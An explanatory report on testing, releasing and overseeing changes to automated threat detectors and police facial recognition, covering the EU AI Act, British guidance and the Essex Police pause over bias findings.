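An adjudicated set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of a model on a set with 100 threats, and each version's true detection rate is 80%. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the highest score will typically be about 87% by chance, even though no version is better than the others. The engineers should choose between versions on one part of the set and test the chosen version once on another.

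The second test uses events that happened after every case in the training data and the adjudicated set. If the team waits 60 days for investigators to settle the labels, it will test the model on threats that are two months old, but if it tests sooner, some labels will be wrong. It can release the model based on its score against the early labels, as long as it scores the model again when the investigators' findings arrive.

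Breaking results down by site can change whether an update looks like an improvement. Suppose a company tests an update on 1,000 threats, 100 of them from one small office. The old version caught 90% at every site. The new one catches 870 of the 900 threats elsewhere but only 60 of the office's 100. Overall recall rises to 93%, but recall at the office falls to 60%, leaving it much less safe. If only 20 of the threats came from the office, the team would struggle to measure recall there, because catching 18 of 20 is consistent with a true recall of about 70% to 97%.

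In *silent running*, the new version scores live events beside the old one without changing what operators see. Suppose that the old version raises the running example's 1,045 alerts a day, the new one raises 1,000, and they share 900. The shared alerts cancel out when the team compares the two:

extra threats caught = threats among alerts only the new version raises − threats among alerts only the old version raises

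If the 100 new alerts contain four threats and the 145 lost alerts contain two, the new version catches 47 threats a day instead of 45. The team can measure this gain without knowing how many threats both versions miss. After a week at the same rate, the new alerts would contain 28 threats and the lost alerts 14, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. Reviewers should judge both groups of alerts without knowing which version raised them.

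Silent running is harder with cameras in public places, because the extra system also processes the faces of passers-by. Essex Police's April 2026 policy on live facial recognition allows parallel trials of other suppliers' software, with the same performance measures as ordinary deployments. It also requires the force to delete the personal data from alerts within 24 hours, so officers would have to settle most disagreements between two systems within a day.

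A limited release shows how operators respond to a new version. The team might run it on a random tenth of the company's computers, so that all the events on each machine go to one version. In 30 days, operators would judge about 3,000 of its alerts. If the new version fails badly on one alert in 10,000, the trial has only a 26% chance of revealing the problem.

The team should write down what will stop the release before it begins, while nobody has a stake in the result. REFINE, for instance, uses a missed threat or a significant drop in accuracy as the signal to rewrite a skill. Each trigger needs a numerical threshold that would seldom be reached by chance. Suppose the team replays 20 old attacks a day through a detector that should catch 90% of them, and decides to stop if it catches 118 or fewer of the week's 140. A detector that still catches 90% would set off this trigger in about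 2% of weeks, and one that catches only 80% would do so in about 92%. The team also needs triggers for harm to people, such as the number of wrongful searches. Otherwise the decision will depend on the loudest complaints, as it did when police chiefs reversed an increase in a face-matching threshold.

To reverse a change, engineers need the old model, its threshold and its rules, and they should practise restoring all three before they have to. Restoring the old version doesn't recover the alerts that operators missed while the new one was running. If the new version in the example ran for 12 days before the team withdrew it, 1,740 alerts that the old version would have raised never reached an operator, and someone should review them. The team should also keep the verdicts from those 12 days out of training until it has checked them.

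### Who decides, and who speaks for the people flagged

Anyone who works with the system should be able to propose a change, and so should outsiders who complain that it flagged them. Neither the proposer nor a manager whose bonus depends on a shorter alert queue should approve the change. The approver needs the test results and the authority to refuse, and should be accountable for the threats the change causes the system to miss as well as the alerts it removes.

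Someone also has to represent the people whom the system wrongly flags. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) mentions a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after a retrospective face search confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. He had no realistic way to object to the software's settings beforehand. A police force can give this role to an ethics committee, and a company can give it to its data protection officer or a staff representative.

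Whoever takes the role needs the power to demand a test or delay a release. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Stopping a change should be easier than starting one. An analyst on a night shift should be able to switch off a faulty rule without approval, but not switch on a new one. Essex Police's policy on camera deployments is similar. A superintendent normally authorises each deployment, but the officer commanding it on the day has "absolute discretion" to suspend or end it. In an emergency, an inspector can authorise a deployment but must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent then decides whether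 it continues. A security team could treat an urgent rule against a new attack the same way.

Small changes don't need all seven steps. An exception that covers one backup server and expires in 90 days may need only a second person's approval and a review sample, because a mistake would do limited damage and the team could find it.

Every change needs a record of the verdicts behind it, its test results, its approver and the version it replaced. Suppose a suppression rule rests on 200 dismissals, and seeded cases later show that the analyst who supplied 80 of them was closing alerts unread. With the record, the team can exclude those 80 and recalculate from the remaining 120, which raises the highest plausible threat rate from 1.5% to 2.5%. The effect of the 80 verdicts on a retrained model is harder to trace, because each verdict shifts many scores slightly. But the team can at least find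 every model trained on them and retrain it without them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these practices for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for remote biometric identification, which covers most face searches of crowds and databases, and for various other police uses. Most SOC tools are probably not high-risk because, according to a recital to the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.

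Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is modest, given that participants in face-matching experiments followed a computer's labels even after researchers told them not to.

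For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each reviewer would accept 30% of false matches, both will accept only 9% when they judge independently, but 30% when the second simply follows the first. The Act does not specify that the second reviewer must not see the first one's answer. According to a recital, one of the two may be the system's operator, and it could be enough to log the checks automatically.

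The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to detention.

Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. This clearly covers a detector that updates itself from each day's verdicts. It may not cover one that engineers retrain every few months, because a provider could argue that each release is a new version that does not learn in use.

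Other articles require providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, though police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data. Organisations that use the system must monitor it. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each result, which would help a team trace a bad change to particular verdicts.

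A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider describes in advance how a system will learn, changes within that description therefore need no new assessment. Turning a tool for finding missing children into one for finding suspects would require a new assessment. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, so a police force that retrains a purchased system may become legally responsible for it.

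Most of this is not yet in force. The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as face identification were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

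### British guidance on monitoring

Police forces in Britain, which the AI Act does not govern, rely on general law and professional guidance. The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* advises each force to appoint a product manager for every tool it adopts, who watches for *data drift*, a change in the cases that the tool receives, and *concept drift*, a change in what those cases mean. Under the guidance, forces should set thresholds that trigger human review, retesting, retraining and another referral to the ethics committee. They should also retest and retrain at regular intervals, even if nothing crosses a threshold.

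The guidance suggests no values for these triggers. It lists retraining as one response to a breach, but retraining on verdicts that the system has influenced can make matters worse. It also sensibly advises forces to watch for suppliers' upgrades, give people inside and outside the force a way to complain, and work out how switching off one system would affect others.

### Why Essex Police stopped its cameras

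Essex Police began regular deployments of live facial recognition in August 2024, using an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026), the force's equality assessment relied only on tests of different algorithms that other forces used. By May 2025, the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained the assessment and warned that nobody had checked the accuracy of the system in Essex.

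By then the force had commissioned its own tests, and one of them led to the pause. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the force stopped deployments after receiving a University of Cambridge study, and waited for a second study by the National Physical Laboratory, which arrived three months later. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit of the force.

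The two studies examined the same supplier's technology at the same threshold of 55. The figures come from Wilding and Booth and from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*:

| | University of Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 188 actors walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford | Software analysed footage from the laboratory's 2022 tests for two other forces |
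| People on the watchlist whom the system identified | 50.7% | 89% |
| Differences between groups | More likely to identify men than women, and Black participants than others | Identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men |
| Was the racial difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Both studies found that false matches were rare. The main bias was in correct identifications, and its direction was unfamiliar. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, said that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. The Cambridge study also reported that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. Chance alone would produce at least four about 4% of the time and at least three 17% of the time, so six cases are too few to be strong evidence of bias.

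Essex Police says that site conditions affect performance, which may explain part of the gap between 89% in the laboratory and 50.7% in Chelmsford. A force that had seen only the laboratory result could have expected to miss one wanted person in nine, but it might miss half on a street like Chelmsford's.

ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex Police paused live facial recognition before the audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* says instead that the force stopped for the audit. The dates support the first account, because the auditors worked in November, nearly three months after the last deployment.

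### How the deployments resumed

During the pause, the force consulted its supplier, an independent data ethics committee and Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. The Cambridge study had suggested a threshold below 55, but the laboratory found no significant bias at 55, 60 or 65. Taylor advised against setting the threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders. He thought lowering it to 51 might not be worthwhile, since it would identify 1.7% more people but increase the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%.

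If both figures are percentage points, his caution is understandable. At about 16,000 faces per deployment, lowering the threshold to 51 would add about 37 false alerts per deployment and find one more wanted person about every seven deployments. The force kept the threshold at 55.

It also looked at outcomes from earlier deployments and found no sign of disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. This check could not have detected the problem that Cambridge found, because people the cameras fail to recognise produce no alert and no outcome. The force also doesn't routinely record the race or sex of people on its watchlists, saying it has no policing need for this information. The ICO wants all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from who is on the watchlists, and that will be difficult without such a record.

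Deployments resumed in April 2026. According to a Corsight announcement reported by Biometric Update, the force had carried out 22 deployments and scanned 353,000 faces by late July. The system raised 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches. If all 173 alerts were correct, the cameras would have missed about 21 people on the watchlists at the laboratory's identification rate, or about 168 at the Cambridge rate. The force's policy provides for regular tests in which volunteers on a special watchlist walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment. The results could show which estimate is closer.

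A count of false matches also leaves out some mistakes. In June 2026 the Essex Police website listed 16 deployments with 145 alerts. None of the alerts was incorrect, but one deployment included an incorrect intervention. The list includes no explanation, but officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert.

The website also reports that the force attributed four earlier false alerts to poor-quality images and, in response, worked with the supplier to make the system reject such images automatically. This may well prevent false alerts, but the system can't find the person in an image it rejects, so the change needs a test of recall as well.

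The rate of those false alerts is uncertain because the counts of faces scanned differ. The force's website gives a total of just over 108,000 faces for 76 deployments, but the 16 deployments listed on the same page add up to about 281,000. Big Brother Watch says 2.5 million people were scanned before the pause. Four false alerts would be one in 27,000 faces using the force's total, or one in 625,000 using Big Brother Watch's figure.

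Essex Police says that its provider, Corsight, has made advances to reduce disparity and is working on more. If the force installs a changed algorithm, neither study will describe the system it is using. The force's policy therefore links new fairness tests to new software. The same caution about relying on the studies applies to new places, and Kent Police has since published a joint policy with Essex, developed from the Essex one.

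### Plans for a regulator that can stop a system

Essex Police commissioned the study, judged the result and decided when to restart. The British government now proposes to give an outside body some of that power. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (4 November 2026) announces a law that would set out specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use these technologies. A new independent body would take over the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

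Forces would also need evidence from independent tests that their technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Much will depend on the choice of test, since one of the Essex studies found a significant racial difference at a threshold of 55 and the other did not.

Reports differ on the body's power to stop a system. Biometric Update reports that it could pause deployments, while IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) describes enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. If the body could order a pause itself, it could act on a failed test at once. If it needed an injunction, it would first have to persuade a judge, and the cameras might keep running in the meantime.

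The government is also considering live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government's consultation drew 13,845 submissions, and that many respondents wanted use of the technology to be exceptional rather than routine. Searching for people who have breached immigration rules would be a new purpose with different watchlists and places, so results from police deployments would not be enough to approve it.

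Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked what powers the new body will have and whether its funding and expertise will match its responsibilities. He wants answers before the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework, goes to Parliament.
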